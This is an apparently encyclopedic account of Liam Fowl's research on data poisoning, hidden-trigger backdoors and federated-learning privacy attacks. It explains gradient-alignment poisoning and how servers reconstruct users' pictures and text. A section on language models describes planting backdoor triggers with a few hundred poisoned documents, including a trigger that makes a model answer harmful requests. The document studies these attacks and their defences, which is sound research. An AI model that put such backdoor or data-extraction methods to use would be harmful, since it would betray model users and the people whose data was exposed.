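# Liam Fowl: career and research in machine learning security

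## Who is Liam Fowl, and how did he come to study the security of training data?

Liam Fowl is an American-trained mathematician who studies the security of machine learning. Most of his papers deal with either data poisoning or privacy in federated learning. In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In federated learning, users keep their data and send a server only model updates computed from it. Fowl did most of this work as a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, where he received his PhD in 2022, and then went to work at Google.

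### Education and collaborators

In his CV, Fowl lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Maryland (2012 to 2016), with high honors and a minor in physics, followed by the doctorate there from September 2016 to May 2022. From May 2017 to January 2018 he also did research unrelated to security at the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. He studied bi-exponential decay, in which a signal is the sum of two parts that fade at different rates. He developed a way to recover the coefficients of such a signal that did better than nonlinear least squares, a standard fitting method.

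Fowl had two doctoral advisers, in different departments. Wojciech Czaja, a mathematician, chaired the dissertation committee, and Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist, was co-adviser. In the acknowledgments of his 2022 dissertation, *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, Fowl thanks Czaja for welcoming him to the department and introducing him to machine learning, and Goldstein for taking him into his research group and helping direct projects.

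Fowl has published mostly with Goldstein's group. In February 2026, the online computer science bibliography dblp listed 26 papers by Fowl besides the dissertation, if a preprint and its published version count as one. Goldstein co-authored 24 of them. Czaja co-authored five, all on poisoning or federated learning.

Two younger researchers appear almost as often. One is Micah Goldblum, who co-wrote 19 of the papers and had started his doctorate in mathematics two years before Fowl, in the same department. He too wrote his thesis under Czaja and then worked for Goldstein as a postdoctoral researcher, according to the *Micah Goldblum* page of the Blavatnik Awards, a prize for young scientists. According to his CV, Goldblum finished his PhD in May 2020, moved to New York University in 2021 and joined Columbia University as an assistant professor in 2024. His first papers with Fowl were about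 defences for trained models, and later ones were about poisoning and privacy.

Jonas Geiping has co-authored 14 papers with Fowl, all on poisoning, backdoors or federated learning. Geiping was at the University of Siegen in Germany when they first published together, in April 2020, and later became a postdoctoral researcher in Goldstein's group.

### Training, and the ways to attack it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training is the search for parameters that make the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training examples, as small as possible. The gradient lists how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter, and so how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Gradient descent takes a small step that way, computes the gradient afresh and repeats. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and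 η for the step size, one step is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples. If the batch contains a photograph of a frog that the network labels "bird", the step shifts the parameters to make "frog" a little more likely for that picture. Every example moves the parameters somewhat, so anyone who controls part of the data has some control over the model.

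Fowl's experiments repeatedly use two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs and airplanes. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually crop them to 224 by 224 pixels. ImageNet is so much larger that some attacks that succeed on CIFAR-10 need too much computation to run on it.

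An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. For example, a model might label a picture of a dog "cat" after changes too small to mislead a person. Attackers usually make such pictures with projected gradient descent, repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raises the model's loss while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on these altered pictures. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

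Data poisoning happens before the model exists. Fowl's dissertation describes it as generally the harder task, since the poisoner does not know what parameters the victim's training will produce. Targeted poisoning, also called an integrity attack, aims to make the model misclassify one chosen input while it behaves normally otherwise. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) give the example of a photograph of an airplane that the attacker wants classified as a frog. The attacker imperceptibly alters a few pictures of frogs so that their numerical representation inside the network lies close to the airplane's. Training on them extends the model's "frog" region to include the altered frogs, and the airplane falls inside it as well. Such an attack is called "clean-label" because the altered pictures still look like frogs and carry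 the label "frog".

Availability poisoning is instead meant to make a model trained on the data perform badly overall. A social media company might alter the photos it displays so that a classifier trained on scraped copies is useless.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker could add a small coloured patch to some of the training pictures of dogs, and the trained model would then label any picture with that patch "dog". The attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the input. A study's assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do are called its threat model, and results under different threat models are not directly comparable.

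Federated learning raises a different worry, about users' data. When a phone keyboard learns to predict the next word this way, each phone keeps its owner's messages and sends only a model update computed from them. The server combines the updates from many phones to improve the model. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server see only the sum of many users' updates.

### The first papers, 2019 to 2020

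Fowl started by studying how to defend trained models. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (May 2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues asked whether a small network can inherit robustness from another network. They used knowledge distillation, in which a compact "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained teacher had a robust accuracy of 44.46%. A student distilled using only clean images kept most of this, at 38.21%. Their new method gave the student an attacked image and trained it to match the teacher's output on the clean version. That student reached 50.22%, better than its teacher.

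Plain distillation did not work with every teacher. A larger network with a robust accuracy of 56.61% produced a student with only 21.69%. The new method produced good students from such teachers in the 2019 experiments, but the problem reappeared in later work. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, cite the method as an early demonstration of the approach and report that a more robust teacher often fails to improve the student, or even harms it. They trace this to training pictures that a small network cannot learn robustly. Sixty separately trained models with Goldblum and Fowl's student architecture all misclassified the same 8,979 pictures. The student memorises noise to match the teacher when the teacher is confident about these pictures, but not when it is uncertain. The figure of 50.22% therefore does not indicate what an arbitrary robust teacher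 will achieve.

In October 2019 the same concern came up in work on few-shot learning, where a model has to recognise new classes from a handful of pictures. A common approach is meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks of this kind. In an inner loop, the network adapts to one task using a few "support" pictures. In an outer loop, the algorithm tests the adapted network on "query" pictures and adjusts the original parameters so that the network adapts better next time.

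In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) found that few-shot models had no resistance to attack. Three prominent methods scored between 70% and 78% on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with five examples per class, but all three scored 0.00% under attack. Their remedy, adversarial querying, attacks only the query pictures during training, because the query loss measures performance after adaptation, which the method aims to protect. Attacking the support pictures too would double the number of attacks to compute, and it brought no gain in a test with one meta-learning algorithm (22.55% robust accuracy, against 23.07% when only the query pictures were attacked).

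The best network trained this way reached a robust accuracy of 31.52%, compared with 25.33% for the same architecture given ordinary adversarial training and then transferred to the new classes. This is a real improvement on zero, but an attacker still succeeds with more than two thirds of the pictures. The network's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 73.01% to 57.87%.

The third of these early studies, *Unraveling Meta-Learning* (Goldblum, Reich and colleagues, 2020), involved no attacker and examined why meta-learned networks do so well with so few examples. It compared how far pictures of one class spread out inside the network with how far apart the classes lie. For one leading method on Mini-ImageNet, the ratio of spread to separation was 1.29, against 3.13 for the same architecture after ordinary training. Tight clusters help because, with a single example per class, the boundary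 between two classes depends on which examples are available, and this matters less when the pictures of a class lie close together. The paper also proves that if the combined variance within two classes is less than a small fraction ε of the total variance, a classifier built from one example of each is right with probability at least 1 − 32ε/(1 − ε).

The team then added the ratio as a penalty to ordinary training. Few-shot accuracy rose in every experiment and sometimes passed that of meta-learning, while training ran up to 13 times faster. *A Study on Representation Transfer for Few-Shot Learning* (2022) later pointed to evidence that plain classification training already gives good features for few-shot tasks. This counts against the 2020 paper's statement that meta-learned features are "fundamentally superior", but supports its finding that ordinary training can catch up.

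### From trained models to training data

Goldstein's group was already studying poisoning when Fowl took it up. The group's University of Maryland page lists two former members, Ali Shafahi and Ronny Huang, who worked on poisoning attacks. Shafahi was first author of the 2018 paper that introduced feature collision, the frog-and-airplane technique described above.

Fowl's first paper on the subject, from September 2019, proposed a defence. Peri, Fowl and colleagues compared each training picture with its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation, and discarded it if their most common label differed from its own. For example, a picture of a frog altered so that its nearest neighbours are airplanes would be discarded. The filter removed 799 of 800 pictures poisoned by feature collision, along with 0.6% of the clean ones. But the attacks in that study worked only on victims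 who adapted an existing network, not on those who trained a new one from scratch.

Two papers from April 2020 show the shift from attacking finished models to attacking training data. *Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues, 2020) still attacked finished models, in this case classifiers built on top of a pre-trained network. It showed that an attacker who knows only that network, and not the final layer, can lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 40%. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) attacked the training data, using methods from meta-learning. Poisoning has the same two loops as meta-learning. In the inner loop, a victim trains on the data, and in the outer loop, the attacker adjusts the poisoned pictures so that the trained victim makes the desired mistake. Huang and colleagues simulated two training steps at a time and worked backwards through them to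 determine how to change the pixels.

Fowl has not explained why he changed subject. Judging from the papers, he seems to have done so because his colleagues were already working on poisoning and the methods he had learned for few-shot learning suited it. dblp lists no paper by him after April 2020 that is mainly about fooling a model that has already been trained.

### The dissertation and the case for publishing attacks

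The dissertation collects four of the later studies and arranges them by the relations between companies, users and third parties. Whether a technique counts as an attack or a safeguard depends on who is using it. In the first chapter, a company gathers data from third parties, one of whom has poisoned it to cause a targeted error. In the second, the company wants to show its users' data publicly without letting outsiders train useful models on it, so it protects the data with availability poisoning. The third and fourth chapters cover the risk to users who send updates to the company's federated learning server, which may be trying to read their pictures or text.

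These were joint projects. Fowl states that, for the first chapter, he helped conceive the central mechanism and formulate the theoretical result, ran a substantial part of the large-scale experiments, and wrote much of the paper.

In one sentence of the introduction, Fowl justifies making attacks public by saying that practitioners and users need to know about the threats and that further research, including research on defences, should follow. He also cites a survey in which industry practitioners ranked poisoning as the most serious attack on machine learning systems. He assumes, without arguing for it in the introduction, that defenders will gain more from the knowledge than attackers. Huang and colleagues acted on a similar view in 2020, when they released their code with ready-made poisoned pictures and encouraged readers to train on them. The CIFAR-10 pictures are harmless, but the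 code is as useful to an attacker as to someone testing a defence.

That sentence is about as close as Fowl comes to a public position. His homepage describes his research and lists papers, and he does not appear to have discussed the risks of AI more broadly in any talk, interview or post.

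## What did his work on data poisoning show?

Fowl and his co-authors showed that an attacker who slightly alters a small share of the training pictures can often decide how a newly trained network will label one chosen picture, even when the training set is as large as ImageNet. They also showed that data owners can use similar alterations to make released pictures almost useless for training. Defences exist against both techniques, but most reduce accuracy or require more computing time, and some become less effective once the attacker knows about them.

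### Witches' Brew and gradient alignment

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical security system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker wants the system to label one particular bag "safe" and can alter a small part of its training set. The changes must be slight enough that a person checking the pictures would still label them correctly. Geiping and Fowl shared first authorship of the paper, which appeared at ICLR 2021.

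An attacker could add a photograph of the bag to the training data with the label "safe". Training on it would push the network's parameters in the direction of the photograph's gradient, but a human checker would catch the false label. The attacker instead alters pictures of bags that really are safe until their combined gradient points the same way. Each time the victim trains on these pictures, the network moves towards labelling the attacker's bag "safe", although that bag never appears in the training data.

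This is gradient alignment. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients g and h and ignores their lengths:

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

Suppose a network has two parameters, and two pictures produce the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3). The products of their matching entries add up to 12 + 12 = 24. Each gradient has length 5, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and training on either picture changes the parameters in almost the same way. If the second gradient were (4, −3) instead, the sum would be 12 − 12 = 0, and a small training step on one picture would do nothing to reduce the loss on the other.

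The attacker takes one network already trained on clean data, keeps its parameters fixed and changes the pixels to make this quantity as small as possible:

1 − cos(gradient of the target with the wrong label, summed gradients of the altered pictures with their true labels)

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients are aligned and the victim's steps are small enough, every step also lowers the attacker's loss. The alignment has to last for nearly the whole of training, but the attacker arranges it for only one set of parameters. In their measurements it lasted, and the average similarity between the gradients stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned network, but not of a clean one.

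On CIFAR-10 they altered 500 training pictures, 1% of the total, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, then gave the target the attacker's label in 90% of trials, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for feature collision. Success depended heavily on knowing the victim's network. On a benchmark that halved the permitted change to 8, poisons made with ResNet-18 worked in 45% of trials against the same design but only 8% against VGG11, an older one. Making the poisons with three designs at once raised the figure for VGG11 to 35%.

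The saving in computation mattered more. MetaPoison, by Huang and colleagues, was the first clean-label attack to succeed against networks trained from scratch, but it required simulating training on 24 networks at different stages. Geiping and colleagues calculated that poisoning ImageNet this way would take one graphics processor more than 500 days. Their own method took less than four hours and needed only a publicly available network. It succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18 with 0.05% of ImageNet altered and a limit of 8.

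Both teams also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing how. Huang and colleagues had succeeded in more than 15% of trials after poisoning 0.5% of CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet, with 0.1% of the images altered and a looser limit of 32. The attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs, but came first in only one. They tried only one target, so the result shows that the service was vulnerable but is weak evidence of how often an attack would work.

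### Making released data useless for training

Availability poisoning can stop others from training useful models on photographs that a company shows publicly. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found a simple way to do this by turning every photograph into an adversarial example and keeping its original label. The company trains a network on clean pictures, freezes it, and then changes each photograph so that the frozen network misclassifies it, moving each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. In one version, the changes push each class towards a particular wrong class, such as every dog towards "cat".

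A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 labelled 6.25% of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 94.56% after ordinary training. The best earlier method had reduced accuracy to 19.85%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45% when the team chose which wrong classes to target, and to 36.63% when they did not.

A network that scores 6.25% on CIFAR-10 does worse than random guessing, which would score 10%, so it has learned something false. Fowl and colleagues attribute this to patterns that networks use but people do not notice. A dog picture altered towards "cat" contains faint patterns that help a network recognise cats. A new network trained on that picture connects those patterns with the label "dog", and later labels real cats "dog".

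Their experiments support the explanation. Random noise of the same size did little harm, leaving accuracy at 90.52%, so altering the pictures is not enough to cause the damage. The victim network correctly classified 99.99% of the altered training pictures but only 6.16% of the clean originals. When the team gave each altered picture the label that the frozen network assigned to it, accuracy on clean test pictures rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. A scraper could not repair the data this way without the frozen network.

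The protection is limited because altered images do not spoil clean ones. With half of CIFAR-10 left clean, a network reached 92.48% accuracy when trained on the clean half and 92.20% when trained on everything. A scraper with enough unprotected photographs can therefore still build a good classifier. The method is better at protecting particular people. In a face recognition test where only some people's pictures were altered, accuracy for those people fell from 86% to 8%.

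Scrapers can also undo much of the protection. Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial training brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to 83.01%. They considered this a poor remedy because it is slow and lowers accuracy even on clean data, for example from 76.13% to 47.91% for a larger network on ImageNet. Others have since found remedies that need less computation. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) cites work by Liu, Zhao and Larson that counters such poisons by compressing the pictures. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) deals with another weakness, which appears when the scraper starts from a pretrained network.

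Newer protections are still vulnerable to adversarial training. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training on the protected pictures gave 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the originals. The researchers consider such a model largely unusable, but it still learned enough from the protected pictures to label about three in four correctly. The researchers also note that owners are at a lasting disadvantage because they cannot change their pictures after releasing them. A scraper can wait for a better countermeasure, and researchers were still proposing new ones in October 2026, as in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026).

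### Backdoors with a hidden trigger

Witches' Brew requires the attacker to choose the target picture in advance. A backdoor removes that limit, but attackers usually put its trigger into the training data, where an inspector may notice it. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used gradient alignment to keep the trigger out of the training data. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify dogs with a small coloured patch as cats. The attacker computes the average gradient for patched dogs labelled "cat", then slightly alters ordinary cat pictures until their gradient points the same way. The patch appears only later, when the attacker uses the backdoor.

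Earlier attacks with hidden triggers had worked only on victims who adapted an existing network. When Souri and colleagues tried two older clean-label methods on networks trained from scratch, average success was about 4%. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered by Sleeper Agent, the trained network gave 85.27% of patched pictures the attacker's label. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 92.31% to 92.16%, so routine testing would not reveal the attack. Success was 44% on ImageNet with 0.05% of the data altered, and about 30% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker prepared the poisons with one network and the victim used another design. Results varied widely around these averages, from almost every patched picture to very few, depending partly on which classes the attacker picked.

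Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a different work with a similar title, is about whether backdoors in language models survive safety training.

In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, the follow-up to Fowl's paper, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of poisoned pictures. Earlier attacks began with randomly chosen photographs, although some photographs make much better poisons than others. Souri's team instead created suitable pictures with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step, and nudged each step slightly towards gradient alignment. They then applied the older attacks to these pictures and kept the most effective ones.

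Targeted poisoning with pictures generated by a diffusion model succeeded in 70% of trials when 50 pictures, or 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, were poisoned, compared with 20% for Witches' Brew. With 100 poisoned pictures on ImageNet, the rates were 80% and 20%. The generated pictures also looked natural. People assigned them to the right class 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for real photographs. However, the attacker needs much more data, because the diffusion model has to learn from most or all of the victim's training set, which someone who can only post a few pictures online may not have.

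### Defences

Geiping and colleagues found that filters like the one in Fowl's 2019 paper did little better than guessing against Witches' Brew, because its poisons are distributed much like clean images. Differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to limit the influence of any single example, did work, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

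Fowl then worked on cheaper changes to training. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested techniques that many engineers already use to improve accuracy. Mixup blends two training pictures and their labels. CutMix pastes a piece of one picture onto another and mixes the labels in proportion. Cutout blanks out a patch, and MaxUp trains on whichever of several altered versions the network handles worst. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 they obtained these results:

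| Defence | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds when adapted to the defence | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup, two pictures | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| Differential privacy, stronger noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

The middle column matters most because an attacker may well know about such common techniques. In that column, the only defence that kept the attack's success rate to 20% lowered accuracy by six points, so the title's claim of no tradeoff applies only to the weaker protection. CutMix did better against an ordinary backdoor with a visible patch. When the attacker had patched every training picture in one class, CutMix reduced the success rate from 100% to 36% and raised accuracy from 85% to 94%, probably because it often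 cuts the patch apart.

Three months later, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) presented a stronger defence in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, which adapted adversarial training to poisoning. At each training step, the defender splits the batch in two, turns one part into poisons aimed at the other, and trains on all the pictures with their correct labels. This teaches the network to resist poisons in general, so the defender does not need to know which pictures an attacker has altered or what the attacker's target is.

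In 20 trials each, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 90% to 0% for gradient alignment and from 69.5% to 10% for MetaPoison, although the attackers knew the defence and adapted to it. In a test that retrained only a network's last layer, accuracy fell from 91.97% to 88.64%, and training took 40 minutes instead of eight. The result is strong for CIFAR-10, but a fivefold increase in training time would be a heavy burden for anyone training a large model.

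Geiping and colleagues also explain why targeted attacks and backdoors are harder to counter than availability poisoning. Availability poisoning makes a model perform badly overall, so the victim can notice the problem and try other ways of training. But a model that misclassifies a single picture, unknown to the victim, appears to work normally.

Later attacks still got past many defences. The two most effective defences in the main tests of Sleeper Agent cut the attack's success to about 15%, but they also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures to 72% or less. Souri, Bansal and colleagues tested seven defences in 2024 and concluded that their attacks bypass them all. Their figures were more mixed, as one filter cut the backdoor's success from 47.71% to 16.21% and lowered accuracy by only two points. The seven did not include the adversarial training against poisons that Fowl had helped to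 develop.

### Poisoning language models

Fowl's poisoning experiments used images, whose pixels an attacker can change by tiny amounts. Text is harder to adjust because a word cannot change slightly. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by letting each position in the text hold a weighted mixture of words while the poison is being prepared. It adjusts the weights by gradient alignment, using the same cosine measure as *Witches' Brew*, and then draws actual words from the mixture.

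They wanted to help data owners find out who has trained models on their text. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret answer, then adds poisoned passages that contain neither. When given the secret prompt, a model trained on the text still tends to rank the secret answer among the most likely continuations. This worked on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters when less than 0.005% of the training text was poisoned. In the best case, the probability of such a match occurring by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. However, the owner needs to know the model's architecture and how it divides text into units.

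*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that large models can be poisoned with about as many documents as small ones. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Some of the training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

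Fowl's results fit this pattern, though nobody designed them to test it. Witches' Brew altered roughly 600 pictures in ImageNet (0.05%), not many more than the 500 it altered in CIFAR-10, a dataset over 20 times smaller. The comparison is only suggestive because the two tests differed in other ways, including the size of the permitted changes.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study shows that planting a backdoor takes few documents. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first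 stage of training survive the safety training that follows, so the study does not show that they would still work in a finished product.

They also gave a reason for publishing, which Fowl's dissertation had not done. They argued that publicity should help defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned data before the defender inspects both the data and the trained model. The argument is weaker for the targeted attacks that Fowl studied, because the defender does not know which input to inspect.

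## What did his work on federated learning show about privacy?

Fowl and his co-authors showed that adding many users' updates together does not keep the underlying data private if the server's operator is willing to alter the model sent to users. In their experiments, altered models let the server recover exact copies of photographs and long passages of text. Critics reply that users' devices could detect an altered model before responding to it, and tests in 2025 largely support them. Adding noise on the device can protect users whatever the server does, but it makes the trained model less accurate.

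### What users were relying on

By 2021 researchers knew that a server could reconstruct a picture from the update computed on it. The usual method was to start with a random picture, compute its gradient and adjust the pixels until that gradient matched the one the user had sent. This worked for one or a few pictures but quickly got worse as the number grew. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) cites a leading attack that recovered only 28% of a batch of 48 ImageNet pictures, by a generous measure. Secure aggregation also mixes in other users' data, so the combination looked safe. In his dissertation, Fowl writes that researchers had thought secure aggregation was enough to ensure privacy in practice.

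Most earlier attacks assumed an "honest-but-curious" server, which sends out the ordinary model and follows the protocol but analyses what comes back. Fowl's papers assume a malicious server, which alters the model before sending it but cannot run its own code on the phone or break secure aggregation. Fowl and colleagues called the honest-but-curious assumption "contrived" when the server is trying to obtain the data.

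### How an update can contain the data

The simplest part of a neural network is a linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and then adds one more number, the bias. Let x be the input, and let s measure how strongly the loss responds to the unit's output. The two gradients are then

gradient for the weights = s × x

gradient for the bias = s

If the input is (2, 5) and s is 0.3, the user sends (0.6, 1.5) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias. The server divides (0.6, 1.5) by 0.3 and gets exactly (2, 5). When the input is a picture's pixel values, the same division recovers the picture.

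Researchers had described this by 2017, but it works only for a single example. With 64 photographs, the result is a blur. Suppose a second user has the input (4, 1) with s equal to 0.1, and so contributes (0.4, 0.1) and 0.1. The server receives only the sums, (1.0, 1.6) and 0.4, and dividing them gives (2.5, 4), which is neither user's data.

### Robbing the Fed

Fowl and colleagues found a way to prevent the blur. The malicious server places a layer of linear units at the front of the network that all measure the same property of a picture, such as its average brightness. Each unit responds only when that measurement exceeds its own threshold, which differs from unit to unit.

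Suppose three pictures have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the thresholds are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The first unit's gradient contains all three pictures, and the second unit's contains the two brighter ones. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the darkest picture, which the division then recovers. This works only if each picture has the same s in both units, which the server arranges through the next layer.

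The gaps between thresholds act as bins, and the server can recover a picture cleanly if no other picture falls in the same bin. The server sets the thresholds so that a picture is equally likely to fall in any bin. This requires only an estimate of how brightness varies across typical pictures, and 0.1% of ImageNet was enough for a close one. With 64 pictures and 128 bins, the chance that a given picture is alone in its bin is (127/128)⁶³, or about 61%.

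In the experiment, the server recovered 65.6% of 64 ImageNet pictures from their combined gradient well enough to identify them, meaning that each reconstruction was closer to the original than to any other picture of the same class in a large comparison set. An attack that Geiping and others published in 2020 recovered 6.25% of the same batch with an honest server. Measuring a wave-like pattern in the pictures instead of brightness raised the new attack's rate to 79.7%. The gap between the two attacks is about tenfold here, although the dissertation describes beating earlier attacks "by orders of magnitude", and the older attack had to work without altering the model.

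In many real systems, each device takes several training steps before it sends back an update, and these steps shift the thresholds. A variant of the attack still identified 70.3% of 64 pictures after eight steps of eight pictures each, but the steps were so small that the thresholds hardly moved.

A server can also use a single narrow bin to recover just one picture per batch. Fowl and colleagues recovered an exact copy of one photograph from the combined gradient of 16,384. It showed a minibus with a legible number plate, which they blanked out for publication. Secure aggregation still hides which user sent a picture, but a number plate or a face in the picture may reveal that.

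The attack's weakness is that the server has to insert a linear layer, because image networks normally begin with small filters that slide over the picture. For full-sized ImageNet pictures and 128 bins, that layer has about 19 million weights, more than all of ResNet-18. The single-picture version needs only about 300,000.

### Decepticons: recovering text

In January 2022 the same group removed the need for an added layer, at least for text. In *Decepticons*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) attacked Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, by changing only their parameters. A Transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. Large linear layers later process the result, and the attack uses these layers as its bins.

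The server reconstructs the text in three steps:

1. It finds out which tokens the users wrote. The table of embeddings receives a noticeable gradient only for tokens that occur in the text, and the size of the gradient shows roughly how often. This works even if the server has altered nothing.
2. It puts the tokens in order. The altered linear layers separate the embeddings, as the brightness bins separate pictures. The server knows the code for every position, so it finds the position that fits each embedding best, subtracts that code and matches what is left to a token from the first step.
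3. It sorts the tokens into sentences. The server alters the attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that passes information between tokens, so that each token carries a piece of its sentence's first token. Tokens with the same piece belong together.

The attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, put over 90% of the tokens in the right position for a single passage of more than 1,000 tokens. When it was given the combined updates of more than 100 users, each contributing 32 tokens, it recovered almost all the tokens and put more than half of them in the right position. TAG, the best earlier attack on text, assumed an honest server. Its accuracy on a small Transformer quickly fell below 20% as passages grew longer, then approached zero.

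The team used Wikipedia articles and treated each one as a single user's text, so these figures come from longer and tidier writing than people type on phones. The amount of text is realistic, though. Fowl and colleagues cite a deployed keyboard system whose updates each covered about 400 four-word sentences, an amount they consider well within the attack's range.

### Isolating one picture or one phrase

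Two further papers deal with very large batches. *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), on which Fowl was one of three joint first authors, describes an attack on image networks that doesn't add a layer. The server edits only the final layer, so that the model has very low confidence in one class, such as goldfish. Goldfish pictures then produce gradients large enough to hide those from the other pictures. If the batch contains several goldfish, the server picks one internal feature and sets a cut-off so that only the pictures on one side of it produce large gradients.

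When the same users take part in every round, as hospitals might, the server can move the cut-off each time and roughly halve the group of pictures. It needed about eight rounds to isolate one picture from 256. Phones may take part only once, so the server estimates the cut-off from other users' updates. In one such test, it isolated exactly one picture in 39% of updates.

This gives the server the gradient of one picture, and the server must still use an older attack to reconstruct the picture from it. For ordinary image networks, the reconstructions remained approximate. The best reconstruction from a batch of 32 scored an average of 17.4 decibels on a standard scale of similarity to the original, compared with 14.0 for the older attack alone.

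Wen and colleagues also noticed that the risk is higher for users with unusual pictures, because the cut-off isolates those pictures first. Such pictures may come from groups that are rare in the data.

*Panning for Gold in Federated Learning* (Chu, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea of selection to text. *Decepticons* tries to recover all the text, and its accuracy falls as more text goes into the sum. But an attacker may want only the sentences that contain a phrase such as "my credit card number is". Chu and colleagues altered the Transformer to pick out such sentences and write them into the update, and they report that this works even when the sum covers an extremely large amount of text.

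### Could users detect an altered model?

Some researchers consider a malicious server too strong an assumption. *TIGER* (2026), which presents an attack on text by an honest-but-curious server, calls that setting more realistic. In *Decepticons*, Fowl and colleagues had already argued that a server curious enough to analyse updates could just as well send out one altered model. It could behave normally in almost every round and attack a single group of users once, and the next ordinary update would overwrite the evidence. Even if the company running the server is honest, a disgruntled employee or an intruder with brief access could carry out the attack.

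There is more evidence for the objection that users could detect the attack. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023), Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues examined earlier malicious-server attacks and concluded that devices could detect all of them. To use the bins of *Robbing the Fed* on an image network, a server must either add a conspicuous layer or make the existing filters pass the picture through unchanged, which means altering about 98% of ResNet-18's weights. The attack by Wen and colleagues makes one picture dominate the gradient, and a device can measure that before it sends anything. The attack stopped working when Garov's team weakened it enough for the measurement to look normal.

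Wang and Li (2025) went further in *Hear No Evil*, arguing that such attacks cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect. They note that if the server sends parameters for a layer missing from the device's own copy of the model, common software either reports an error or ignores them. This is a good answer where the device already has a trusted copy, but it does not help in one case that *Robbing the Fed* considered, where an outside organisation uses a federated learning service to train a model it designed on other people's devices.

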